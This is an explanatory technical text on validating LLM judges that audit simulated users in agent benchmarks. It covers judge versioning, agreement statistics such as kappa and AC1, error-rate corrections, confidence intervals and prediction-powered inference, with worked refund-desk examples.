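In the coding domain, the auditor passed 11,771 of the 12,076 conversations it examined, or 97.5%. The other 305 include verdicts of "uncertain" as well as "invalid". The plan called for 14,000 conversations, so 1,924 have no verdict. If broken conversations were more likely to go without an audit, the true pass rate is lower.

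In the health domain, the auditor recorded whether each conversation offered an opportunity to show a trait and whether the simulated patient then showed it, rather than giving an overall verdict. The receptive, well-informed patient visibly showed 81% of the traits it had an opportunity to show, compared with only 18% for the guarded, impatient patient with little medical knowledge. Much of the guarded patient's behaviour was compatible with its card but gave no clear sign of the traits on it. A patient like this would usually pass under the rule used in the other domains, because failing to show a trait doesn't contradict the card. The 95.7% is therefore evidence that users seldom contradicted their cards, but it doesn't establish that they played their characters recognisably.

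GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, did most of the simulating and most of the auditing, so the audit was closer to a self-check than to a review by a stronger model. Judges can be biased towards their own output.

### Keeping the judge fixed

If the developers change the judge or its prompt halfway through, the error count can change even though the simulator has not. They should therefore record the exact model version, the full prompt and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. They should also run the judge twice on some transcripts to see how often its verdicts differ.

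Recording the judge as "GPT-4o" is too vague, because OpenAI released several dated versions under that name. Once OpenAI withdraws a version, nobody can repeat an audit that used it or apply the same audit to a new simulator. Anyone comparing a new result with a published GPT-4o figure should first check that OpenAI still offers the version used. If it doesn't, the only fair comparison is to run a new judge on both the old and the new transcripts, which is possible only if someone saved the old ones.

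A judge with downloadable weights avoids this problem. Anyone with enough hardware can still run the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 that Zheng and colleagues used.

Researchers face the same choice when a model grades part of the agent's work. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) adapted τ²-bench to five languages used in Southeast Asia and kept the original benchmark's grader, GPT-4.1. Yano and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b, an open model, for their Japanese retail tasks. Keeping the original grader makes new scores easier to compare with old ones, while an open grader remains available as long as someone keeps a copy.

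An old judge will eventually be much weaker than the alternatives. When the developers replace it, they should run both judges on the same transcripts and publish both counts, so readers can see how much of any change came from the judge.

### Choosing a simulator and explaining failures

Yano and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol for two audits of J-tau, their Japanese version of τ-bench. The first was to choose which open model should play the customer. The judge classified errors in each customer message by type and severity, with an extra category for Japanese that was not fluent. The table gives the share of conversations with any error, followed by the share with a critical error.

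| Simulator | Agent: GLM-5.2 | Agent: Qwen3.5-397B | Agent: Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% / 23.9% | 62.0% / 22.1% | 53.7% / 18.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.6% / 50.0% | 77.0% / 45.6% | 65.6% / 34.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.3% / 49.3% | 83.6% / 52.3% | 70.3% / 41.7% |

GLM-5.2 had the lowest rates with every agent, so Yano and colleagues made it the default customer. They also checked whether it behaved better when the agent was another copy of GLM-5.2, and found no sign that it did.

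The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages. A judge that flags too much is likely to do so for all three simulators, which would raise every number without changing the order. The percentages are well above most of the rates human readers found in the English versions of these tasks. The language, the extra category and the strictness of the judge could all have contributed to the difference.

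The judge found a critical error in 23.9% of conversations. In the main experiments, with GLM-5.2 playing the customer, the GLM-5.2 agent failed only 10% of its trials overall and 18% in retail, where it did worst. Unless the two sets of conversations were very different, some conversations with a critical error must have ended in a pass. Either the errors helped the agent, which would mean that the benchmark's scores are too high, or the judge called errors critical that had no effect on the result, which would mean that it raises false alarms. The published percentages don't show which explanation is right.

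In the second audit, the judge read only failed trials and attributed each failure to the agent, the customer or the evaluation framework (the database, the tools and the scoring). It also had to quote its evidence, state its confidence and answer "uncertain" where necessary.

Including the framework as a possible cause was important. Yano and colleagues also ran the judge on a Japanese version of the tasks, which they had machine-translated using Nguyen and colleagues' method. In that version, customers gave their names in Japanese script while the database stored them in the Latin alphabet, so searches failed. Some tools also accepted only English values. The judge blamed the framework for 54 of the GLM-5.2 agent's 86 retail failures in that version, compared with 4 of 63 in J-tau. Without that option, the judge would have had to blame either the agent or the customer for the translation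 problems.

Across five agents on J-tau's retail tasks, the judge attributed 125 of 398 failures to the simulated customer. In most of these, the customer had ended the conversation before the agent could finish. The rule about when to stop appeared only in the general guideline for playing a customer, which Yano and colleagues had translated into Japanese. They suspected that the simulator followed the translation less faithfully than the English original. To test this, they repeated the trials with the guideline in English and an instruction to speak Japanese. Each agent had 342 trials under each version.

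| Agent | Passes: Japanese guideline | Passes: English guideline | Customer blamed: Japanese guideline | Customer blamed: English guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 291 | 299 | 16 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 279 | 305 | 36 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 259 | 258 | 15 | 8 |
| gemma-4-31b | 249 | 271 | 37 | 19 |
| llm-jp-4.1-33b | 234 | 260 | 21 | 10 |

With the English guideline, the judge blamed the customer for 57 failures instead of 125, which is good evidence that the judge had found a real problem. The total number of passes, which this judge did not decide, also rose by 81.

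The change also affected the ranking. gpt-oss-120b came third of the five agents with the Japanese guideline and last with the English one. Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but gpt-oss-120b went from 10 passes ahead of gemma-4-31b to 13 behind. So even when every agent faces the same simulator, developers can't assume that the simulator's errors will cancel out. Yano and colleagues still kept the Japanese guideline, because they wanted the whole benchmark to be in Japanese.

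Auditing only the failed trials leaves the judge with far fewer transcripts to read. For the five agents with the Japanese guideline, it had to read 398 of 1,710. But any trial that an agent passed because of a simulator error was among the 1,312 it did not read.

### Rejecting bad turns during the conversation

A checker can also review each of the simulator's drafts during the conversation, before the agent sees it. If the checker rejects a draft, the simulator tries again. At the refund desk, the agent would then never see order number 77105. This needs at least one extra model call per turn, but it can stop an early mistake from spoiling the rest of the conversation.

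Zheng and colleagues compared two methods of this kind with an ordinary simulator. In "Verify", the model that plays the customer also decides whether its draft is acceptable. In "Reflection", it criticises and revises the draft. They tried both methods with six models on retail tasks, airline tasks and tasks adapted from MultiWOZ, an older collection of booking conversations. This gave 18 comparisons for each method, all on the 100-point ARGUS score.

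| Method | Score rose | No change | Score fell | Range of changes | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | 12 | 1 | 5 | −2.4 to +4.8 | +0.9 |
| Reflection | 3 | 0 | 15 | −5.7 to +3.2 | −1.4 |

Verify helped slightly on average, while Reflection usually made the simulator worse. This is probably because the simulator's own model did the checking. If it misses a condition when writing a message, it may well miss the same condition when checking it. Reflection can also introduce errors into a draft that was already correct.

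A separate, stronger checker might do better, and these results don't rule that out. But it would have to run on every turn, which would use up much of the money the developers saved by choosing a small simulator. They would also need a different judge for the final audit, because if one model both rejects bad turns and scores the finished conversations, errors it can't recognise will pass both checks.

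Helping the simulator keep track of its goals worked better than having it check its drafts. Zheng and colleagues' own method makes the simulator update a list of unfinished goals before each reply, which raised the retail score by 8 to 22 points, depending on the model. Teja and colleagues prompted the simulator to write down what it had tried, what had happened and what to do next. For the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, this raised the share of tasks completed exactly as instructed from 80.0% to 93.5%, averaged over five styles of assistant reply. But for the smaller Qwen3-32B, the same prompt lowered the share from 25.2% to 16.8%, so it may not help the small simulators that most need it.

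## Checking the judge against human labels

Yano and colleagues' audit didn't establish whether their judge was raising false alarms, and a judge's verdicts alone can't show that. To find out, developers need people to label some of the same transcripts, then compare those labels with the judge's.

### Collecting the labels

Human labelers need everything the judge had: the scenario, the transcript, the tool results and the list of errors. They should not see the judge's verdicts, because a flag draws attention to a turn and the explanation beside it makes the verdict easy to accept. If they built one of the simulators, they shouldn't know which simulator wrote which conversation. The transcripts should not include any that the developers used to write the judge's prompt, since the prompt can fit those examples too well.

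At least two people should label the same items independently, so that the judge's agreement with them can be compared with their agreement with each other. If two careful labelers agree on only 80% of items, a judge that agrees with each of them 80% of the time is doing about as well as a third labeler would. The developers should calculate the agreement between labelers before the labelers discuss their differences. The labelers can then settle each disagreement to produce one set of reference labels.

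In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose using this comparison to decide whether to accept a judge. Their judge scores replies from an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Experts would grade the same replies without seeing the judge's scores, and the judge would pass if its agreement with the experts was indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with one another. The researchers have not yet carried out this step.

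The rule is weak when the sample is small, because almost any judge is then "not distinguishable" from an expert. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge this problem for a similar rule at an earlier stage, noting that failing to detect a difference is not evidence of equivalence. It is safer to decide in advance how much worse than a person the judge may be, and then collect enough labels to rule out a larger gap.

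When errors are rare, checking the judge takes many human labels. If 2% of a simulator's turns are wrong, a random sample of 100 turns will contain two errors on average, and there is a 13% chance that it contains none. Developers can save work by having people label every turn the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest, shuffled so that the labelers can't tell which are which. The two groups then need different weights in any calculation about the whole set. This method quickly shows how many flags are false alarms, but it is less helpful for finding errors the judge missed, because those are rare among thousands of unflagged turns.

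### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

Suppose the refund shop's simulated customers write 3,000 turns. Two people label every turn, settle their differences, and agree that 60 turns contain an error. The judge flags 136 turns, 48 of them correctly.

| | People: error | People: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the turn | 48 | 88 | 136 |
| Judge does not flag it | 12 | 2,852 | 2,864 |
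| Total | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of turns on which the judge and the people give the same label:

(48 + 2,852) ÷ 3,000 = 96.7%

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Since nearly all the turns are correct, a judge that flagged turns at random would still match the people's label most of the time. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for this with the same formula:

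(raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The two measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

*Cohen's kappa* assumes that each side hands out its labels at random but keeps its own overall rate of flagging. If people mark a share *h* of the turns as errors and the judge flags a share *j*, chance agreement is *h* × *j* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *j*). At the refund desk *h* is 0.02 and *j* is 0.0453:

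chance agreement = 0.02 × 0.0453 + 0.98 × 0.9547 = 0.9365

kappa = (0.9667 − 0.9365) ÷ (1 − 0.9365) = 0.48

*Gwet's AC1*, which the statistician Kilem Gwet published in 2008, uses the average of the two rates, *m* = (*h* + *j*) ÷ 2, and puts chance agreement at 2 × *m* × (1 − *m*). Here *m* is 0.0327:

chance agreement = 2 × 0.0327 × 0.9673 = 0.063

AC1 = (0.967 − 0.063) ÷ (1 − 0.063) = 0.96

The same verdicts give a kappa of 0.48 and an AC1 of 0.96 only because the two measures estimate chance agreement differently, at 94% for kappa and 6% for AC1. As errors become rarer, kappa's estimate rises towards 100% and AC1's falls towards zero, so AC1 approaches raw agreement.

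These figures are easier to interpret alongside the results for a judge that never flags anything and the agreement between the two people before they discussed their labels. Suppose each person had marked 60 turns, with 51 in common.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and people | 96.7% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Judge that never flags anything, and people | 98.0% | 0 | 0.98 |
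| One person and the other | 99.4% | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The judge that never flags anything scores better on raw agreement and AC1 than the judge that found 48 of the 60 errors. The first judge makes 60 mistakes, all missed errors, while the second makes 100, of which 88 are false alarms. Both measures treat a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, so a judge can score well by flagging nothing. Only kappa gives the first judge a score of zero and shows a wide gap between the second judge and a person.

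### The case for AC1

Researchers who use AC1 reasonably object that kappa can be low for good raters when errors are rare. If the same judge checks a much worse simulator, one that gets 1,500 of its 3,000 turns wrong, and still catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 3% of the correct turns, it will flag 1,200 turns rightly and 45 wrongly. Raw agreement falls to 88.5%, but kappa rises from 0.48 to 0.77. Someone who compared kappas across the two simulators could easily conclude that the judge had become more skilful, even though it catches the same share of errors and wrongly flags the same share of correct turns.

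AC1 changes in the opposite direction, from 0.77 for the bad simulator to 0.96 for the good one. Neither statistic is a fixed property of the judge, so a threshold such as "0.8 is strong agreement" means different things at different error rates.

The lower kappa also reflects a real drop in the share of the judge's flags that are correct, from 96% with the bad simulator to 35% (48 of 136) with the good one. This problem arises when auditing any good simulator, and here a developer who takes the flags at face value will count more than twice as many errors as there are.

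The table of four counts is therefore the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate any of these measures from it. The two most informative are the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real errors it flags (48 of 60, or 80%), and its *specificity*, the share of correct turns it leaves unflagged (2,852 of 2,940, or 97%). The judge that never flags anything has a sensitivity of zero because it misses every error. Developers also need both measures to correct the error rate for the judge's mistakes.

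### The ARGUS validation

Zheng and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly than most. They drew 90 conversations at random, half from retail tasks and half from MultiWOZ, covering three types of simulator and three underlying models. Five authors labelled them on the twelve ARGUS criteria. All five labelled the same 15 conversations, and they divided the other 75 equally, so each person labelled 30. This gave 150 pairs of human and model verdicts for each criterion.

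They compared two judges with these labels, using identical prompts. One was their usual judge, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, and the other was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The table gives some of the results. The figures for people are AC2, and the rest are AC1. AC2 is a more general version of AC1 that gives the same value for yes-or-no labels.

| Criterion | People with each other | Qwen3 with people | GPT-5.4 with people |
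|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.896 | 0.807 | 0.528 |
| Ungrounded confirmation | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.539 |
| Constraint violation | 0.828 | 0.603 | 0.701 |
| Conditional logic | 0.464 | 0.498 | 0.518 |
| Protocol failure | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.986 |
| All twelve criteria | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.748 |

Overall, Qwen3 agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other, and agreement between the two models was 0.775. Zheng and colleagues conclude that Qwen3 is a sound judge and that the criteria don't depend on a particular model. The overall figures support these conclusions, but the results for some individual criteria don't.

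GPT-5.4's AC1 of 0.528 on hallucination means that it disagreed with the annotators on at least 23% of the pairs. For yes-or-no labels, AC1's estimate of chance agreement can't exceed 50%, so raw agreement was between 53% and 76%. The same calculation puts Qwen3's disagreement with the annotators between 10% and 19%.

AC1 doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 or the annotators flagged more. GPT-5.4 may have applied the rule against invented details more strictly, for example by flagging harmless remarks such as "I'm at work". It may also have caught inventions that the annotators missed. Someone would have to reread the disputed conversations to find out. Whatever the cause, an audit that swapped Qwen3 for GPT-5.4 could report a very different hallucination rate for the same simulator. A developer can't assume that a newer or more capable model will apply a list of errors as intended.

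On constraint violation, Qwen3 agreed with people less than GPT-5.4 did, and far less than people agreed with each other. The gap between Qwen3 and people was wider on this criterion than on any other, and simulators failed it most often. The overall figure of 0.812 hides this gap because it also includes criteria that are easy to check, such as whether the simulator wrote the end marker correctly.

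On conditional logic, agreement between people was only 0.464. Neither judge did worse, but no judge can be shown to be accurate on a criterion when the people who wrote it apply it inconsistently. Rewriting the criterion, or the "if this, then that" rules in the scenarios, would probably help more than changing the judge.

The sample also limits what these numbers can support, because the agreement between people comes from just 15 conversations. The annotators agreed perfectly on "state confusion", where the simulator mixes up two orders, but simulators failed this criterion in only 3% to 5% of Zheng and colleagues' retail tests. At that rate, 15 conversations would contain fewer than one case on average, so the annotators may have agreed only because there were no cases to find. Half of the 150 pairs for each judge also come from those 15 conversations, so one mistake by the judge on any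 of them can count five times. And because the annotators were authors of the paper, outsiders who had only the written criteria might agree less.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a different judge would change their conclusions. They had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rejudge the retail conversations for six simulation methods on each of four Qwen models. The two judges' scores were strongly correlated (linear correlation 0.873). The judges agreed on which method was better in 55 of 60 comparisons (91.7%) between pairs of methods tested on the same Qwen model. When Zheng and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks, their own method ranked first under the DeepSeek judge at least 95% of the time for every Qwen model.

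This is good evidence that the ranking of methods doesn't depend on Qwen3's peculiarities. It is weaker evidence about the error rates, because no people took part and two judges can rank methods identically while both miss half the errors. As DeShong and colleagues point out, judges that share a bias can agree and still be inaccurate.

The DeepSeek comparison also contains a real example of the gap between the agreement measures. On protocol failure, the two judges gave the same verdict 93.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.624. Those two figures imply an AC1 of about 0.93.

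### Reviewing labels that a model has already assigned

A quicker check is to show people the model's labels and ask them to correct any mistakes. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) did this in *CUEing User Simulators*, a study of whether simulated customers make an agent fail in the same ways as real ones. They used a language model to help attribute each failure to the user, the agent or the environment, and to sort the agent's failures into types. Researchers reviewed three batches of 100 conversations and refined the categories as they went. The last batch needed one correction.

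In the review, a researcher judged few of the model's labels to be wrong. This is different from 99% agreement between the model and a person. Measuring agreement would require a second person, or the same person on another day, to label the same items without having seen the model's labels. Kantharuban and Mueller don't call their result agreement, and they list their reliance on model labels among the study's limitations.

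The difference between reviewing a model's label and labelling independently matters most when more than one label is defensible. Suppose the simulated customer, Mara Lind, gives order number 77105, and the agent finds no order and declines the refund without offering to search by name. The model judge attributes the failure to the customer. A reviewer who reads that label and its explanation will probably accept it, and the case will count as agreement. Someone labelling independently from a blank form might blame the agent for giving up too soon, which would count as disagreement.

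Reviewers also miss wrong labels. A reviewer who notices only a fifth of them would make one correction in a batch that contained five. The number of corrections is even less informative when few turns contain errors. If 2% of the turns are wrong and the judge never flags anything, a reviewer who catches every mistake would change only two labels in 100.

Developers who can manage only a review can make it more informative by planting some wrong labels. If the reviewer catches five out of ten, the batch probably contains about twice as many real mistakes as the reviewer corrected. This assumes that the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange.

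### Agreement on scores and on rankings

When the judge gives grades instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the results don't fit in a two-by-two table. *JFTA-Bench*, a test of how well models diagnose faults in complex equipment, compared four versions of a simulated user built on Qwen3-8B: the original model, one trained on example conversations, and two trained on example conversations first and then with reinforcement learning, one using PPO and the other GRPO. GPT-4o graded their replies from 0 to 3 for "fuzziness" (describing symptoms vaguely instead of naming the fault) and from 0 to 2 for naturalness. Two people graded 50 examples in the same way. The table gives the average totals out of 5.

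| Grader | Original model | Trained on examples | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 2.94 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.66 |
| Person B | 1.54 | 3.14 | 3.12 | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 1.57 | 3.75 | 3.67 | 3.82 |

All three graders ranked PPO first and the original model last, although their scores differed. *JFTA-Bench* takes this as a sign that GPT-4o is a reasonable stand-in for people when comparing simulators. That seems right for comparing trained with untrained models, but less certain for choosing among the trained ones. Person A's scores for PPO averaged 0.08 points higher than those for training on examples, or four points in total over 50 replies.

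The scores themselves are hard to interpret because the two people disagreed. Person A scored the original model nearly twice as high as Person B did. GPT-4o's score for that model was within 0.03 of Person B's, so a study would have found excellent agreement if it had used only Person B's scores and very poor agreement if it had used only Person A's.

It also seems that GPT-4o and the people did not grade the same replies. The average of 50 whole-number grades has to be a multiple of 0.02. All of the two people's averages for fuzziness and naturalness meet this condition, but several of GPT-4o's do not, such as 0.63 and 2.29 for fuzziness. GPT-4o's averages are also identical to those in the benchmark's main evaluation. Unless GPT-4o gave fractional grades or graded each reply several times, its averages must come from a different number of replies. Even if they had graded the same replies,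 matching averages would be weak evidence of agreement, because two graders can have the same average and disagree on every reply.

Pairwise comparison avoids some of these problems because people who use a scale differently can still agree on which of two conversations is better. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, trained a model to write descriptions of real users for a simulator to follow. GPT-5.4 mini compared each simulated conversation with the real one and scored its fidelity from 1 to 10.

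To check this judge, Mehri and colleagues took 100 real conversations and made two simulations of each, one from a description by their trained model and one from a description by the same model before training. They chose the simulation that was closer to the real user, without seeing the scores or knowing which model had written each description. Their choice matched the judge's on 88 of the 100 pairs.

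| Difference between the judge's two scores | Pairs on which the judge matched the human choice |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 33 of 41 (80.5%) |
| 2 points | 17 of 20 (85.0%) |
| 3 points or more | 38 of 39 (97.4%) |

Encouragingly, the judge was most reliable when it reported a large difference. But Mehri and colleagues left out ties, so the 88% applies only to pairs that the judge scored differently. If, for every 100 pairs it scored differently, the judge had tied another 50 in which people saw a clear difference, it would have picked the better simulation in only 88 of 150 pairs, or 59%.

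Guessing would match about half of the human choices, so 88% is well above chance. A tougher comparison would be a rule that always picks the trained model's simulation. That model's simulations scored much higher on average in the main experiments (4.95 against 3.41), so the rule might match many of the human choices while ignoring the text. Mehri and colleagues also labelled the pairs themselves and do not report how often two people agreed, so it is unclear how close 88% is to the best any judge could do.

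A pairwise result can support a claim that one simulator is better than another, but it can't support an error rate. A judge that scored every conversation three points too high would still put every pair in the right order.

### Kappa deflation

Studies that validate judges often report only raw agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured how many points higher raw agreement is than kappa, a gap they call "kappa deflation". They tested 21 judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, from nine companies on three public collections of paired answers with reference labels.

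| Collection | What the judge has to decide | Average gap | GPT-4o: raw agreement | GPT-4o: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Which answer people preferred, or a tie | 38.6 points | 83.2% | 0.451 |
| JudgeBench | Which answer is correct | 23.7 points | 66.7% | 0.309 |
| RewardBench | Which answer the reference labels favour | 10.2 points | 88.3% | 0.745 |

Every judge's kappa was lower than its raw agreement on every collection. Norman and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from the formula, but they show how large the gap is in practice. They recommend that researchers report kappa, or a similar measure, as the main result.

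The gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench probably has another cause besides chance agreement. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement there at about one third, because there are three possible labels. A raw agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. They probably left out the comparisons that people had called ties when they calculated raw agreement, but included them when they calculated kappa.

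An invented example shows how much excluding ties could matter. Suppose people call a quarter of the comparisons ties and divide the rest evenly between the two answers. A judge never calls a tie, but matches them on 85% of the other comparisons. Without the ties, its raw agreement is 85% and its kappa is 0.70. With them, its raw agreement is 64% and its kappa is 0.42. Ties account for most of the gap between 85% and 0.42. Any agreement figure that excludes ties is therefore suspect, including Mehri and colleagues' 88%, though it would be a mistake to subtract 39 points from every published figure.

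Kappa can't distinguish good judges from bad ones when all the reference labels are identical. This happens with RewardBench because the standard way of loading it always puts the favoured answer first, so every judge gets a kappa of zero, however good. After Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898. The same problem would arise at the refund desk if the labelled sample contained no errors. A judge that raised one false alarm in 100 turns would have a kappa of zero, and the developers would still not know how well it could find errors.

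Newer models from OpenAI did better on JudgeBench, where kappa rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench the same three models scored almost the same, at 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. A judge's rank also depended heavily on the collection. GPT-4o ranked eighth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and eighteenth on JudgeBench, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth to twentieth. Checking a simulated customer against a scenario is a different task from those in the public collections. A good result on one of them is a reason to try a judge, but the developers still have to label their own transcripts.

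## From flags to an error rate

The share of turns a judge flags can differ from the hallucination rate. The refund-desk judge flags 4.5% of turns, although only 2.0% contain an error, because its 88 false alarms outnumber its 12 misses.

The share of outputs a judge flags can be close to the true error rate even when many of its verdicts are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes an audit of models that sometimes recommend items missing from a catalogue. The judge made 24 mistakes, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, which moved the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

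Counting whole conversations instead of single turns makes the gap larger in absolute terms. If errors and flags are independent from turn to turn, 37% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one flag (1 − 0.9547¹⁰), but only 18% would contain an error.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The flagged turns consist of real errors that the judge caught and correct turns that it flagged by mistake. Adding the two gives the share of turns it flags:

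observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The judge's sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.97, so the observed rate is 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.045. Developers know the observed rate and want the true one. Solving the equation for it gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

At the refund desk, this is (0.0453 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0153 ÷ 0.77, or 2.0%.

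Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. (They treat a correct answer as the positive result, so their "sensitivity" corresponds to specificity here.)

The correction gives the right answer if the developers know the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. In practice they estimate both from human labels, and when errors are rare, a small mistake in the specificity has a large effect:

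| Specificity used in the formula | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.7% |
| 0.97 | 2.0% |
| 0.98 | 3.2% |

The estimated error rate depends much less on the judge's sensitivity than on its specificity. Using a sensitivity of 0.70 or 0.90 instead of 0.80 gives an estimate of 2.3% or 1.8%. To measure the specificity to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 1,100 correct turns.

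Suppose people label 600 randomly chosen turns, and the developers use those labels only to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected error rate would be uncertain by about 2.1 percentage points either way. If the developers ignored the judge and counted the errors in the same 600 turns, the uncertainty would be about 1.1 points.

Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. For all seven judges they tested, the human labels gave a more precise estimate on their own than when used to correct the judge, though the difference was small for the best judges.

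### Labelling the flagged and unflagged turns

A better use of the judge's flags is to choose which turns people read. At the refund desk, people label all 136 flagged turns and a random 500 of the 2,864 unflagged ones.

| Group | Turns | Labelled | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 136 | 136 | 48 | 48 |
| Unflagged | 2,864 | 500 | 2 | 2,864 × 2 ÷ 500 = 11.5 |
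| All turns | 3,000 | 636 | 50 | 59.5 |

The estimated error rate is 59.5 ÷ 3,000, or 2.0%, with a 95% range of about 1.7% to 3.0%. All of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, because people have read every flagged turn. Labelling more unflagged turns would narrow the range. Labelling 636 turns at random and ignoring the judge would give a wider range, about 1.2% to 3.5%.

This method doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The labels give an estimate of 81% for the sensitivity (48 ÷ 59.5), but the sample contains only two missed errors, so the true value could be from about 54% to 94%. The error rate is less uncertain because most of the errors are in the group that people read in full.

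Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give theoretical support for combining the groups in this way. They proved that when people label a large random sample of all the items, no standard method is more precise than averaging the error rates people found in each group, weighted by group size. Labelling every flagged turn improves on random labelling when errors are rare, because a random sample would include few of them.

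Labelling only the flagged turns saves money, but it gives only a lower limit on the error rate, because it removes false alarms without finding the errors the judge missed. The resulting rate here would be 48 ÷ 3,000, or 1.6%. It would still be 1.6% if the judge had missed 432 errors instead of 12, even though the true rate would then be 16%.

### How uncertain the estimate is

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The simplest method for an error rate takes the observed share of errors *p* among *n* labels and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For 2 errors in 500 turns, this gives −0.2% to 1.0%, which has an impossible lower end and an upper end that is too low.

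The *Wilson interval* works better for small samples and rare errors. Its ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. Two errors in 500 turns give an error rate between 0.11% and 1.45%, or 3 to 41 errors among the 2,864 unflagged turns. Adding the 48 errors in the flagged group gives the overall range of 1.7% to 3.0%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares many kinds of interval in simulations and recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results from fewer than 100 items.

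Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, used Wilson intervals when they checked a simulated user against people. The simulator judged whether an assistant's final answer was satisfactory. People reached the same verdict in 72 of 89 conversations (81%, interval 72% to 88%). When the simulator rejected the answer, people agreed in only 8 of 18 cases (44%, interval 25% to 66%). The overall agreement rate looks fairly precise, but the interval for rejections includes 50%, so it is unclear whether most of them were right.

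If the labelled turns contain no errors, a shortcut called the *rule of three* puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3 ÷ *n*. This is because the chance of finding no errors in *n* turns is (1 − true rate)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when the true rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. If people had found no errors in the 500 unflagged turns, the rate in that group could be as high as 0.6%, or 17 missed errors. The overall rate could then be up to 2.2%.

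The rule also applies to a judge that catches nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human readers confirmed 23 defects in them. The gate caught none of the 23, so its sensitivity could be up to 3 ÷ 23, or 13%. The Wilson interval gives a similar upper limit of 14%.

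These formulas assume that the labelled turns are independent. The refund desk's 3,000 turns come from 300 conversations, and errors tend to cluster within a conversation, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formulas give. The developers can account for this with a *cluster bootstrap*, in which they draw whole conversations at random with replacement, recalculate the rate, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much it varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with scientific papers, keeping all the comparisons from one paper together. Arawjo found that ordinary bootstrap intervals were usually too narrow with fewer than 100 items, so relying on a cluster bootstrap with only a few dozen conversations would be unwise.

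### Prediction-powered inference

Some newer methods combine a random sample of human labels with the judge's verdicts on everything else. The best known is *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses the labelled sample to measure how far the judge's count is off, then subtracts that error from the judge's count on the remaining turns.

Suppose people label a random sample of 600 of the 3,000 turns and find 12 errors, while the judge flags 27 of the same turns. The judge overcounts by 15 turns, or 2.5% of the sample. It flags 109 of the other 2,400 turns, or 4.5%. Subtracting the overcount gives an estimated error rate of 4.5% − 2.5% = 2.0%.

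The human labels alone would also have given 2.0%, and adding the judge makes the estimate less precise. Chen and colleagues' formulas imply that these 600 labels, combined with the judge's verdicts in this way, give only as much precision as about 270 labels used on their own. The judge makes 100 mistakes over the 3,000 turns, more than the number of real errors, so subtracting its average overcount adds a lot of noise.

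A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts a weight. It starts from the human error rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it according to whether the judge flagged more or fewer of the remaining turns:

estimate = human error rate + weight × (flagged share of unlabelled turns − flagged share of labelled turns)

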